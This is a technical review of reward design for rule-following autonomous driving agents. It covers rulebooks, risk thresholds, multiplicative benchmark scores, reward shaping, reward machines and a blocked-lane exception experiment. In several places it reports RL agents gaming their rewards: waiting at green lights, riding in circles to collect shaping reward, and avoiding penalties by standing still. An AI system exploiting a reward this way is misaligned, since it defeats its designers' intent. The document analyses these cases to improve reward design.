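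Averaged over the 15 variants, the new method's violation of the top rule, on collisions and clearance, was 0.0038, against 0.00006 for the standard method. A lexicographic comparison of these averages would favour the standard method, even though it lost in 13 variants. In one of the two exceptions, the new method briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the other the vehicle cutting in pushed the car onto the shoulder. Anyone evaluating a rulebook therefore has to choose between comparing individual trajectories and counting the wins, and comparing average scores.

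The method finds one trajectory at a time and does not train a policy. A learning agent could use the same idea by changing its reward during training, but each change would make the critic's estimates out of date.

### Setting a threshold for risk

Wongpiromsarn puts the decision about risk into the rules. Each rule has a threshold and a risk measure, which reduces the possible violation scores of a trajectory to one number. The rule's new score is the amount by which this number exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not. For the blocked car, a threshold could treat any collision risk below one in a million as zero. Crossing and waiting would then tie on collisions whenever the road is clear enough, and lower-priority rules would decide between them.

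The risk measure matters as much as the threshold. The table compares two of the options in the example of the car approaching pedestrians.

| Risk measure | Driving on | Slowing gently |
|---|---|---|
| Average collision score | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Average over the worst 1% of outcomes | 22.5 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

Another measure, value at risk, is the score that the outcome has a given probability of not exceeding. At 99.9%, driving on scores zero because the 0.1% chance of a collision is just low enough to be ignored, so the car keeps its speed and stays in its lane. At a stricter level with a threshold of zero, the car must either brake to a stop or keep its speed and move a metre out of its lane. It moves over if the threshold for lane keeping allows a metre; otherwise it brakes.

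Wongpiromsarn proves that the new scores form an ordinary rulebook over the car's own trajectories, so the preferences are never circular. Any trajectory whose risks are all within their thresholds is optimal. If another trajectory has a lower risk on some rule than the optimal one, it must also have some chance of doing worse on a rule that does not rank below the first. Engineers can use this to explain a choice to a regulator.

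A threshold that looks strict for one manoeuvre may be lax over a year. A car that accepted a 0.1% chance of hitting someone each time it passed such a group, and passed ten such groups a day, would have a collision about every 100 days on average. The probabilities in the example are illustrative, but the same multiplication applies to any threshold for a single manoeuvre.

The method is better suited to evaluating finished plans than to training. The existing algorithms for finding optimal behaviour under a rulebook work only with average risk and with violation scores that add up along a trajectory. They cannot use the worst case or the average of the worst 1%, the measures that treat rare accidents differently from frequent small faults.

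### Multiplying instead of adding

Driving benchmarks often use a simpler scheme, in which hard rules act as a gate for the soft ones. The nuPlan simulator, which replays 15-second scenes from real traffic, is an example. As Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, describe it, its closed-loop score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, compliance with the speed limit and comfort, on a scale from 0 to 100. A violation of a hard rule, such as a collision, sets the score to zero. In symbols:

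score = g₁ × g₂ × … × (weighted average of the soft scores)

Each g is 1 if the car obeys a hard rule and 0 if not. This is in effect a two-level priority order with weights inside the lower level, so comfort and progress can't make up for a collision within a single scene.

When scores are averaged over many scenes, better soft scores can outweigh crashes. A planner with perfect soft scores that crashes in 5% of scenes averages 95, while one that never crashes but has soft scores of 94 averages 94. Something similar happened when Jaeger and colleagues tested planners in traffic that reacts to the car. PlanTF had a better collision score than Diffusion Planner, 95.2 against 93.1, but it made less progress and had a lower overall score, 76.1 against 82.7.

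Which rules act as gates also matters. If crossing a solid line set the score to zero, even a lawful crossing would score worse than waiting and no better than a crash.

Jaeger and colleagues use multiplication in the training reward as well. At each step, their agent earns the percentage of the route it has just completed, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for each soft rule. The factor is 1 if the agent keeps the rule. A serious violation ends the episode, so the agent earns nothing for the rest of the route. Collisions and red-light violations also subtract one point.

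They compared this reward with that of Roach, a widely used CARLA agent from 2021. Roach's reward adds up terms for the desired speed, position and orientation, so a car standing at a red light collects points for having the correct speed of zero. Some agents learned to wait at green lights until the lights turned red again. The simple reward prevents this by limiting the total to 100 points for a complete route.

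The comparison used the CARLA driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The batch size is the number of samples used in each update of the network.

| Training reward | Batch of 256 | Batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Simple reward | 21 | 38 |

The Roach reward worked better with small batches because it guides the agent at every step toward what a good driver would do. With large batches, training on the Roach reward got stuck on policies that did not drive on many routes. Large batches matter because they let many simulators collect data in parallel. With 300 million samples and batches of 16,384, the agent trained with the simple reward scored 64. Roach scored 22, and an agent that imitates a rule-based planner scored 62. The planner, which has inside information about the test scenarios, scored 73. On nuPlan,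 the agent trained with the simple reward scored 91.3 with replayed traffic and 90.6 with reactive traffic, more than any other purely learned planner in the comparison but slightly less than the best rule-based one.

These results are strong evidence against rewards that sum finely balanced terms, but not against priorities, since ending the episode after a collision also ranks safety above progress. They do show a practical problem with very large top weights. Jaeger and colleagues note that almost every attempt early in training ends in a crash, so a final penalty must be small enough not to discourage the agent from starting to drive.

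The multiplied reward also handles the blocked car well. Suppose a designer adds a factor of 0.5 for driving across a solid line, and passing the van covers 3% of the route. Crossing loses 1.5 points, but waiting loses all the points for the rest of the route. Behind a slow tractor, the agent can still complete the route without crossing, so overtaking would lose 1.5 points and save only time. Without discounting, the agent would pass the van and stay behind the tractor, as British law requires, even though the reward doesn't encode the exception.

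This agreement is fragile. Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry, so it would overtake a tractor that was slow enough. It would also cross a solid line to pass a parked van where the law forbids this. The reward makes crossing depend on whether the agent can finish its route, which is not one of the law's reasons for allowing it, though it often coincides with them.

### Orders that no reward can express

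Choosing weights is difficult, and some preferences cannot be expressed with any weights. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Most reinforcement learning uses such rewards. They proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, whether a task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories.

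One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. Another requires an agent to choose different actions in two states. Zip merging is a driving version of this. Suppose two cars reach a merge one after the other, and a driver should let exactly one of them in. The driver can let in only the first, only the second, both or neither. If the choice does not affect which cars appear, the rewards for the two decisions add up. The total for "only the first" plus the total for "only the second" then equals the total for "both" plus the total for "neither", so the two correct policies cannot both score higher than both wrong ones.

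The obstacle disappears if the state includes whether the driver has already let a car in. Many traffic rules need this kind of memory. A driver may turn right at a German green arrow only after stopping, so the reward has to depend on whether the car has stopped. Someone who caused an emergency cannot use it as an excuse, so the reward has to depend on how the car got into the emergency. Robustness also needs memory, because it depends on the worst moment of a trajectory rather than on a sum of rewards for individual steps. Each addition to the state makes it larger, which slows learning.

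Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment, or reports that none exists. Its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. When they applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states, it found no suitable reward for many of them, so tasks without a suitable reward are not rare. The algorithm is impractical for driving because a real street has far too many states to list.

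Another of their theorems shows that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who has found weights that produce the right order on one street therefore cannot assume that a single set of weights will do so on every street.

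## Reward shaping: when it speeds learning and when it changes the goal

A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still be hard to learn from. If the blocked car earns a point only for reaching the end of the street, an untrained agent may need thousands of attempts to earn one. Engineers add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Some of these only help the agent find the best policy sooner, while others change which policy is best.

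### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from s to s′, the training program adds the following to the ordinary reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

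Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, because each state's potential counts as a gain when the agent arrives and as a loss when it leaves. The remainder is γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the last state has zero potential, only −Φ(first state) remains, which no policy can influence. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The paper also proves a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy.

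Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, illustrates the danger with a cyclist who loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, the cyclist gains 2 points by stepping forward and loses only 1 by stepping back, so it can collect points for ever by going back and forth. With a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the cyclist still gets the extra 3 points for going forward but loses them again for going back. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for riding towards its goal and no penalty for riding away, and ended up riding in circles around the starting point.

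The proof covers which policy is best but not how fast the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid. They set the potential of each square to its true value under the best policy, which should be ideal guidance. Agents that started with an estimate of 0 for every action learned quickly, but those that started with −1 or 1 had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

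The factor γ can also turn the shaping reward for a small improvement into a penalty. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 2, this happens whenever a step raises the potential by less than about 0.02. The agent still learns the right policy if it trains long enough, but the feedback along the way is misleading.

### Why a traffic rule has to be part of the goal

Suppose a designer encodes the solid line as a potential of −5 while the car is across it and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.997, the shaping reward subtracts 4.985 points when the car crosses, adds 0.015 for each further step across the line, and adds 5 when the car returns. Discounted to the moment of crossing, these add up to zero, whether the car spends four seconds or forty in the oncoming lane. The agent may cross less often early in training, but the shaping gives a fully trained agent no incentive to stay in its lane.

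Deducting 1 point for every second the agent spends across the line gives it a reason not to cross. Engineers often call this deduction shaping too, but it changes which policy is best. A traffic rule is meant to alter behaviour, so it must be part of the goal itself, either as a term in the basic reward or as a condition that ends the episode. A potential can then help the agent learn sooner what that goal requires. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on direct reward terms.

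### A potential built from priorities

Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, tried to turn a priority order into a potential without hand-tuned weights. In their main example, a car drives around a walled track under seven requirements, which they sort into three classes and rank with safety first, then the target, then comfort. The safety requirement is never to hit a wall, and the target is to complete a lap. The five comfort requirements are to stay near the centre, keep above a minimum speed, keep below a maximum speed, steer gently and send smooth commands.

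The basic reward is 1 when the car reaches the target and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when the car reaches the target, violates a safety requirement or runs out of time.

Each requirement gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance, the opposite of a violation score. Safety scores are either 0 or 1, while the others can take any value in between. The potential Ψ adds up the scores after multiplying each by the scores of all requirements in higher classes. With one requirement per class, this gives:

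Ψ = safety + safety × target + safety × target × comfort

The table applies the formula to an invented version of the blocked lane. The safety requirement is no collisions, the target is the end of the street, and the comfort requirement is staying on the right side of the line.

| State | Safety | Target | Comfort | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the van | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 |
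| Beside the van, across the line | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6 |
| Past the van, back in lane | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 |
| Crashed into the van | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| End of the street, in lane | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The added reward is the change in potential, so the car loses 0.2 by moving out and gains 0.6 by passing the van and returning. It loses 1.6 if it crashes beside the van.

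The formula protects safety strictly in this example, because every safe state has a potential of at least 1 and a crash has 0. It is less strict about the other two classes. The car has a higher potential behind the van than beside it, even though it has made more progress beside the van and progress outranks comfort. The formula also gives the line more weight as the car advances, which no traffic law does. Keeping to the correct side is worth up to 0.1 when the car has covered a tenth of the street and up to 0.9 when it has covered nine tenths.

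None of the three classes suits a rule with an exception. If the rule against crossing the line is a comfort requirement, progress takes priority over it whether or not the car has a lawful reason to cross. But if it is a safety requirement, the first crossing ends the episode, even if that crossing is lawful.

### Results on tracks and robots

Berducci and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: driving alone, following another car, landing a spacecraft next to an obstacle, and walking on two legs over flat and rough ground. They trained ten agents for each combination of task and reward, each from a different random seed, and tested every agent in 50 episodes. For the two driving tasks, the table shows the percentage of episodes that met the safety requirements and the percentage in which the car also completed its lap.

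| Reward | Driving alone: safe | Safe and completed | Following: safe | Safe and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's hand-made reward | 74 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| Robustness of the whole episode | 38 | 32 | 94 | 12 |
| Robustness over a sliding window | 0 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Sum with equal weights | 99 | 69 | 74 | 73 |
| Sum with decreasing weights | 96 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Hierarchical potential | 97 | 73 | 100 | 99 |

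When the car drove alone, the hierarchical potential was no better than a sum with weights of 1 for safety, 0.5 for the target and 0.25 for comfort, but it did clearly better when the car had to follow another. The difference was largest in the task of walking over rough ground, where 85% of episodes with the hierarchical potential were safe and successful, against 29% with the expert's reward and 3% with either sum. Nobody tuned the sums' weights for these tasks, so the results show that fixed weights transfer badly between tasks, though good weights may still exist.

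*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version, adds three tasks and reports that the method comes within 5% of the best reward in all eight on a measure that combines safety, the target and comfort. In the hardest new task, a simulated humanoid walking to a goal, 74% of the method's episodes were safe and successful, compared with 99% for the expert's reward and 0 for both weighted sums.

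The researchers also trained agents without the comfort requirements. The next table shows the average percentage of time the driving agents met each requirement.

| Comfort requirement | Trained with comfort | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone: near the centre | 39 | 33 |
| Driving alone: above minimum speed | 48 | 89 |
| Driving alone: below maximum speed | 99 | 36 |
| Driving alone: gentle steering | 27 | 8 |
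| Driving alone: smooth commands | 70 | 32 |
| Following: not too close | 55 | 85 |
| Following: not too far behind | 90 | 61 |
| Following: gentle steering | 23 | 15 |
| Following: smooth commands | 78 | 41 |

Adding comfort requirements improved most of the figures, and Berducci and colleagues conclude that these requirements help in every task. But an agent rewarded for keeping a comfortable minimum distance kept it less often than one without that reward. It apparently followed more closely to avoid falling too far behind, since both requirements belong to the same class and the shaping potential weighs them equally. On a public road, following too closely is much more serious than falling too far behind.

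The researchers then ran the trained policies on F1TENTH cars, which are one-tenth scale. To prepare the agents for differences between the simulator and the physical cars, they varied the sensor noise and the response to steering and speed commands during training. One car drove around a 21-metre track, and another followed a leading vehicle around a shorter one. This demonstrates that the policies can work outside the simulator, but the researchers give no success rate.

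These requirements come from a race track, which has no lane markings, traffic lights or oncoming cars. The journal version leaves legal and ethical requirements to future work.

### Whether the guarantee holds

Both versions of the paper state that the hierarchical potential preserves the best policy. The basic reward doesn't include comfort, so if this were strictly true, the comfort requirements could only break ties in what a fully trained agent does, but agents trained with them drove differently.

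A mismatch in the discount factor may explain this. The added reward in both versions is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), without γ, and the proof assumes no discounting (γ = 1). But the appendix to the first version lists γ = 0.99 as the default in all five environments, and the journal version lists the same value for its four classic control tasks. The journal version also says that the experiments used the formula without γ.

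With discounting, the added reward splits into two parts:

Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s) = [γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)] + (1 − γ)Ψ(s′)

Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of the form in square brackets leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The remaining term gives the agent 1% of the potential of each state it enters when γ = 0.99, so the agent earns more by spending time in states that are safe, far along and comfortable.

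The one percent left over at each step adds up over a lap. At 3 m/s, a lap of the 21-metre track takes about 70 steps at ten steps a second, so the point for completing it is worth 0.99^70, or about 0.49, at the start. With seven requirements, the potential can be as high as 7. If it averages 4 over the lap, the leftover rewards have a discounted total of about 2, roughly four times the value of completing the lap.

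The end of an episode also causes a problem, even without discounting. Müller and Kudenko explain that the potential must be zero in every final state, including the last state before a time limit cuts the episode short. Otherwise, the total shaping reward depends on the state in which the episode ends. In the example, the hierarchical potential is zero after the crash but 3 at the end of the street, and the published formula does not correct for this.

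Suppose the car can either set off past the van, with a 40% chance of reaching the end of the street and a 60% chance of crashing, or wait behind the van until time runs out. Under the basic reward, setting off is better, averaging 0.4 points against 0 for waiting. The uncorrected potential adds 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 points for reaching the end, −1.8 for a crash and 0 for waiting. Setting off then averages 0.4 × (1 + 1.2) − 0.6 × 1.8 = −0.2 points, so waiting is better.

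The shaping has changed the best policy for the better. The basic reward treats a crash and a long wait as equally bad. Correctly built potential-based shaping would preserve that mistake because it guarantees that the best policy stays the same, which is useful only to the extent that the basic reward is right.

The leftover reward and the uncorrected ending probably explain some of the effect of the comfort requirements. Limited training may explain the rest, since the driving agents trained for only a million steps and shaping can influence an agent that has not yet found the best policy. Repeating the experiment with γ in the formula and a final potential of zero would help separate the two causes. One advantage of omitting γ is that every increase in potential, however small, brings a positive reward. But a designer who wants comfort or legal rules to count should put them in the basic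 reward, where others can check them, instead of relying on an error in the shaping.

### When the reward arrives

When a rule concerns the order or timing of events, a training program can score it at the end of the episode, over a window of recent states, or at every step.

The first option is the most faithful to the formula, but the agent has to work out which of several hundred actions produced the score. In the experiments by Berducci and colleagues, agents that received the robustness of the whole episode often learned only to be safe. On rough ground, 98% of their walks were safe and none reached the target. The delayed score may not be the only cause, because one badly broken requirement determines the robustness of the whole set, so progress on the others doesn't change the score.

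A sliding window gives earlier feedback, but it did even worse in most of the tasks. The window also has to be at least as long as the period the rule covers. For example, a two-second window cannot show whether a driver restored the gap within three seconds of a cut-in.

The program can use a reward machine to give a reward at every step without storing the whole past. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) proposed reward machines as a standard form for rewards written in various formal languages. A reward machine is a small automaton, meaning a set of states with rules for moving between them, that tracks the agent's progress. For the German green arrow, it needs three states: "has not stopped", "has stopped" and "has broken the rule". The machine moves to the second state when the car stops, and to the third if the car turns without having stopped. The agent observes the machine's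 state along with the road, which gives it the memory the rule requires.

Rules with time limits also need clocks. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, build a machine that starts a new clock whenever a time limit begins. In their worked example, an agent must reach a region between positions 3 and 5 and return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. The rule about restoring a gap after a cut-in has a similar structure.

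The machine treats positions near the edge as partly inside and partly outside. It starts with a weight of 1, and the reward at each step is 0.1 times the weight that currently counts as compliant. At position 3.1, it treats the agent as outside with a probability of 0.4. Half of this weight remains in use to monitor for later departures, and the other half, 0.2, is put on a clock, so the reward falls from 0.10 to 0.08. At the next observation, the agent is exactly on the edge. Half of the 0.2 on the first clock counts as having returned, but 0.2 of the main weight moves to a second clock, so the reward drops to 0.07. The agent then moves well inside. The second clock still has time left, so its 0.2 counts as compliant again. The first clock has run out, so its remaining 0.1 is permanently lost and the reward can never rise above 0.09 again.

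Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the rule with certainty. They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, most of which used robot arms or hands and none of which involved driving. The agent had to visit one region and then another while staying within safe limits. In the harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. They compared agents that used the machine with agents that received robustness as a reward at every step and relied on stored observations or a network with its own memory to track the past.

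Without a time limit, agents with a reward machine quickly learned to satisfy the rule every time, and the other agents matched them in only one of the five tasks. With the time limit, the other agents did much worse, while those with a reward machine satisfied the rule always or nearly always. The two groups differed in both reward and memory, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

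These experiments also depart from the theory by using a discount factor of 0.99 throughout. The theory discounts more weakly while the agent is not yet in a compliant state, so that reaching one late reduces the return only slightly. With a constant 0.99, a fast but risky route can score better than a slow and certain one.

Memory is the method's main limit. The machine may need a new entry for each clock, and its list had room for 50 entries in the experiments. When the list is full, the program discards new entries and the agent permanently loses the reward attached to them. In dense traffic, a car would need clocks for every vehicle that cuts in, and could lose reward for situations it handled correctly.

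The potential can also depend on the state of a reward machine. Ng and colleagues used a similar idea for an agent that had to collect flags in a set order. They added the number of collected flags to the state and based the potential on the estimated number of steps left. At the green arrow, the potential could rise when the machine moves to "has stopped", so the agent gets some reward well before it completes the turn. The best policy stays the same as long as the formula includes γ and the potential is zero when the episode ends.

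## Learning a lawful exception: the blocked-lane experiment

In a 2024 experiment, Bogdoll and colleagues put three driving rules into an agent's reward and reduced the penalty for breaking two of them near an obstacle. The trained agent passed the obstacle in most test runs, but most of the improvement came from giving it a simpler way to steer. The tests also measured whether the car arrived, not how lawfully it drove.

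### An earlier experiment with fixed penalties

Bogdoll and colleagues mention one earlier project on rule exceptions, *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning* by Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020). The researchers trained 40 simulated cars on a small network of one-way roads with nine junctions and no traffic lights. All the cars shared one policy and drove for 500 steps of 0.2 seconds. At each step, a car's reward was its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 point for every rule it was breaking. The rules required cars to slow down at junctions, keep their distance from the car ahead and use the right-hand lane when it was free. For comparison, they also trained cars without these penalties. Neither version had a separate penalty for crashing, but a crashed car stood still for a while and earned nothing.

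Over 20 repetitions, the cars trained with rules crashed less and drove more slowly. The researchers then varied the traffic from 10 to 80 cars. Collisions kept rising with traffic when the cars were trained without rules. They stayed much lower when the cars were trained with rules, but the roads became congested, and beyond a certain number of cars, adding more no longer increased the total distance driven.

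The rule on distance may have been stricter than the researchers intended. A car's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its braking rate, but the printed rule uses 2av². The researchers set a to 2, so a car that has just detected another car 50 units ahead breaks the printed rule at any speed above about 3.3, far below the maximum of 50. If the program used the same formula, much of the added safety could come from driving very slowly.

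Talamini and colleagues suggest that a car trained this way could learn to break a rule when that is the only way to avoid a crash, for example by overtaking where the rules penalise it, but they did not test this. They also gave the same penalty whether or not the car had a good reason to break a rule, which the blocked-lane experiment was designed to change.

### From a picture to a steering command

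*Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Qin, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, describes in detail how the agent's choice of a sideways offset becomes a movement of the car.

The agent first receives a picture from a virtual camera 15 metres above the road, pointed straight down at a spot 10 metres ahead of the car. A dashed line in the picture marks the planned path. Qin removed the trees from the simulated town so they would not hide the road.

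The agent then picks one of seven actions. While the car is in its lane, each action stands for a sideways distance from the planned path, ranging from 3.5 metres on one side to 7 metres on the other in steps of half a lane (1.75 metres). Once the car has left its lane, four actions keep it at its current distance and the other three bring it back to the lane centre.

A generator turns the chosen sideways distance into a trajectory. It uses Frenet coordinates, which describe a position by its distance along the planned path and its distance to the side. A bend in the path becomes a straight line in these coordinates, so moving 3.5 metres sideways is described the same way on every street. A target speed, a target sideways distance and the time allowed for reaching them determine exactly one smooth curve. Qin fixed the target speed at 10 m/s and the time at 4 seconds, so the agent chooses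 only the sideways distance.

During training, the rulebook scores this curve and the score becomes part of the reward. A controller steers the car along the curve, and the cycle repeats until the car crashes, reaches the end or runs out of steps.

The simulator's ground truth about the obstacle affects what the agent learns, but the trained agent can drive without it because it no longer needs the rulebook. The overhead picture is a bigger barrier to using the method on real roads, because no ordinary car has a camera 15 metres above it.

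Because the speed is fixed, the blocked car also can't stop and wait. Qin did the work partly because a car that strictly obeys the lane rule may stop and hold up traffic. The agents that choose trajectories can't show whether the rulebook solves this problem, since they would keep moving with or without it.

### The reward and its switch

The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above staying in the lane and staying on the road, which share the lower of its two levels. Bogdoll and colleagues write all three rules as "always" formulas in linear temporal logic and check them on one planned curve at a time. A curve scores −1 for a rule if any point on it breaks that rule, however serious the violation, and 0 otherwise.

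Several factors scale these scores. With the penalties written as deductions, Qin's version of the reward at each step is:

reward = finish − speed − c × collision − ρ × l × (d × out of lane + off road)

- "Finish" is 60 points if the car reaches the end of the test stretch in its proper position on the road, 10 if it reaches the end but is still out of position, and 0 at all other times.
- "Speed" is 1 point for every metre driven at less than 10 or more than 50 km/h.
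- "Collision", "out of lane" and "off road" are each 1 if the car breaks that rule and 0 if it does not.
- The length l is the distance in metres that the car covered in the last step, and d is its distance in metres from the planned path, presumably without a sign.
- The factor c sets the size of the collision penalty.

The paper includes a general scaling factor in the lane rule but doesn't give its value. The thesis uses the distance d instead, so the penalty grows as the car moves further over. Neither document gives a value for c.

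The hierarchy coefficient ρ is normally 1 but drops to 0.1 near an obstacle, which cuts the penalty for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth. The collision penalty stays the same. In a rulebook with more levels, the program would multiply each rule's penalty by the coefficients of its own level and every level above it. If the second and third levels both had a coefficient of 0.1, third-level penalties would be cut to a hundredth.

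On a clear road, all the coefficients are 1 and the order of the rules has no effect on the reward. Avoiding a collision then outweighs staying in the lane only if c is large enough. Near an obstacle, the coefficient increases the relative weight of the collision rule, but the reward is still a weighted sum, so it doesn't guarantee the order.

The switch turns on when the start or end of the current curve is within 10 metres of the obstacle, in front or behind. Taken literally, this rule misses some curves that pass the obstacle. At 10 m/s, a four-second curve is 40 metres long. If it starts 15 metres before the obstacle and ends 25 metres beyond it, neither end is in the zone, and the full penalty applies to a manoeuvre whose penalty the switch was meant to reduce. Qin gives the car's actual speed as 20 to 30 km/h, at which a four-second curve would be 22 to 33 metres long. The rule would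 miss fewer curves at those speeds, but it would still miss some.

### What a crossing costs

The table below applies the thesis's formula to a hypothetical case in which the car drives for 20 metres at a constant distance from the centre of its lane, then returns and reaches the end in the right position. It leaves out discounting and the short stretches in which the car moves out and back.

| Distance from lane centre | Penalty, switch off | Total with finishing reward | Penalty, switch on | Total with finishing reward |
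|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 m | 35 | 25 | 3.5 | 56.5 |
| 3.5 m | 70 | −10 | 7 | 53 |
| 5.25 m | 105 | −45 | 10.5 | 49.5 |

A car that has to move over by half a lane earns points by crossing even with the switch off. If it has to move over by a full lane, the penalty exceeds the finishing reward after about 17 metres. With the switch on, this would take about 171 metres, more than twice the length of the test stretch.

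The agent may still go around the obstacle when the total is negative, because a crash loses c points and ends the run without a finishing reward. With the switch off, the crossing that totals −10 is better than a crash if c is above 10. For a long obstacle that keeps the car out of its lane for 30 metres, c would have to be above 45. With the switch on, both crossings earn points and so are better than a crash whatever the value of c, which is the clearest benefit of the switch in this reward.

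If the scaling factor for the lane rule were 1 instead of the distance d, the agent would lose 20 points for a 20-metre crossing with the switch off and still have 40 left, so crossing would be worthwhile without any exception. Whether the agent needs the exception therefore depends on scaling factors that the researchers tuned by experiment.

The remaining tenth of the penalty is useful, even though a lawful crossing should strictly score zero. It increases with both the distance from the lane centre and the length of the crossing, so the agent scores higher by moving over no further than necessary and returning promptly. The finishing reward also encourages it to return, since ending the run in the oncoming lane earns 10 points instead of 60.

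The lower penalty for leaving the road is harder to justify. With the switch on, the penalty for driving on the pavement 3.5 metres from the lane centre is 0.45 points per metre, compared with 0.35 for the same distance into the oncoming lane. Over 20 metres, the pavement penalty is only 2 points higher, compared with a difference of 20 points when the switch is off. If the car could get past by moving 1.75 metres onto the pavement, the penalty would be 5.5 points, which is lower than the 7 points for moving a full lane into the oncoming traffic.

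Qin states that the coefficient should apply only to rules that conflict with a higher one. A blocked lane puts avoiding a collision in conflict with staying in the lane, but usually not with staying on the road, because the oncoming lane is part of the road. Staying in the lane and staying on the road nevertheless share a coefficient because they are on the same level. Qin argues that a car that leaves the road also leaves its lane and so incurs both penalties. However, the extra penalty for driving on the pavement is small once the switch is on. A third level, or a coefficient for each rule, would have kept the full penalty for leaving the road.

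### Training and results

The researchers generated the 1,000 CARLA scenes automatically, all in the same simulated town. The starting points are arbitrary, and the obstacles, taken from CARLA's library of objects and vehicles, are at least 5 metres from either end of the test stretch. The researchers used 800 scenes for training and 200 for testing. Because all the scenes come from one town, the tests show how the agent handles new arrangements of obstacles but give little evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar streets.

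Training followed a curriculum, in which an agent learns an easy task before a harder one. The agent spent the first 3,000 steps learning to follow empty roads. The obstacles then appeared, and training continued up to 40,000 steps.

Bogdoll and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network, learns the value of each action directly from experience. DreamerV3 first learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and then practises on the model's predictions, so it needs fewer steps in the simulator.

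The researchers trained six agents, four that controlled steering and acceleration directly and two that chose trajectories. "Switch off" in the table means ρ was always 1, so these agents still received the full penalties for breaking the rules. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the exception, not the effect of including rules in the reward.

| Algorithm | Agent's output | Switch | Result |
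|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | Steering and acceleration | Off | Almost no successful runs |
| Rainbow | Steering and acceleration | On | Almost no successful runs |
| DreamerV3 | Steering and acceleration | Off | Almost no successful runs |
| DreamerV3 | Steering and acceleration | On | Almost no successful runs |
| DreamerV3 | Trajectory | Off | Learned to pass obstacles |
| DreamerV3 | Trajectory | On | Learned faster and did best, with more than 70% of runs successful |

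The researchers measured how far the car had travelled along the road by the end of the run. They also scored each run 1 if the car reached the end in the right position, 0.5 if it reached the end without returning to the lane, and 0 otherwise. The best agent did better than the others on both measures. Qin gives the figure of more than 70%, but the paper and the thesis show the benefit of the switch only as curves.

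Choosing trajectories made the largest difference, and it also made the task easier in several ways at once. The agent no longer had to learn to control its speed, and it had a ready-made action for returning to the lane centre. Its rewards also reflected more of what lay ahead, because the rulebook evaluated the whole planned curve rather than only the car's current state, as it did for agents that controlled the car directly.

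The four agents with direct control also trained for only 40,000 steps, compared with 10 million for the learning agent in the original CARLA experiments. In a preliminary test by Qin, DreamerV3 learned to follow a road with direct control in about 30,000 steps, but it had no obstacles to avoid. The deductions for speed, lane and road all depend on the distance driven, so an agent that could brake could avoid every penalty by standing still. This may have kept some of the agents from discovering the finishing reward. The results show that choosing trajectories helps an agent learn quickly, but they don't show that direct control would fail with longer training or a different reward.

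The evidence for the switch is weaker. The researchers report six trained models, one for each combination. Two training runs of the same algorithm can turn out quite differently by chance, so several runs of each would have made the comparison more reliable. Qin also used small tests, with 20 runs every 400 steps. If an agent's true success rate is 70%, a single test of this size will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. The agent with the switch stayed ahead over many tests, so chance in the tests is unlikely to explain its lead, but a lucky training run still could.

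The comparison also lacks an agent with a low lane penalty (ρ = 0.1) both near obstacles and on clear roads. If that agent passed as many obstacles as the agent with the switch, the benefit would come from the lower penalty and not from recognising the situation. The switch should still help the car keep to its lane on a clear road, but neither measure would capture this.

### How the agent failed

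Bogdoll and colleagues report that the agent usually failed by returning to its lane too early and hitting the obstacle. Qin shows two other kinds of failure. In one run the car changed lanes too late, and in another it left the road to avoid the obstacle and hit something at the roadside. One would expect this last failure from a reward that only lightly penalizes leaving the road near an obstacle, although a single run cannot prove the connection.

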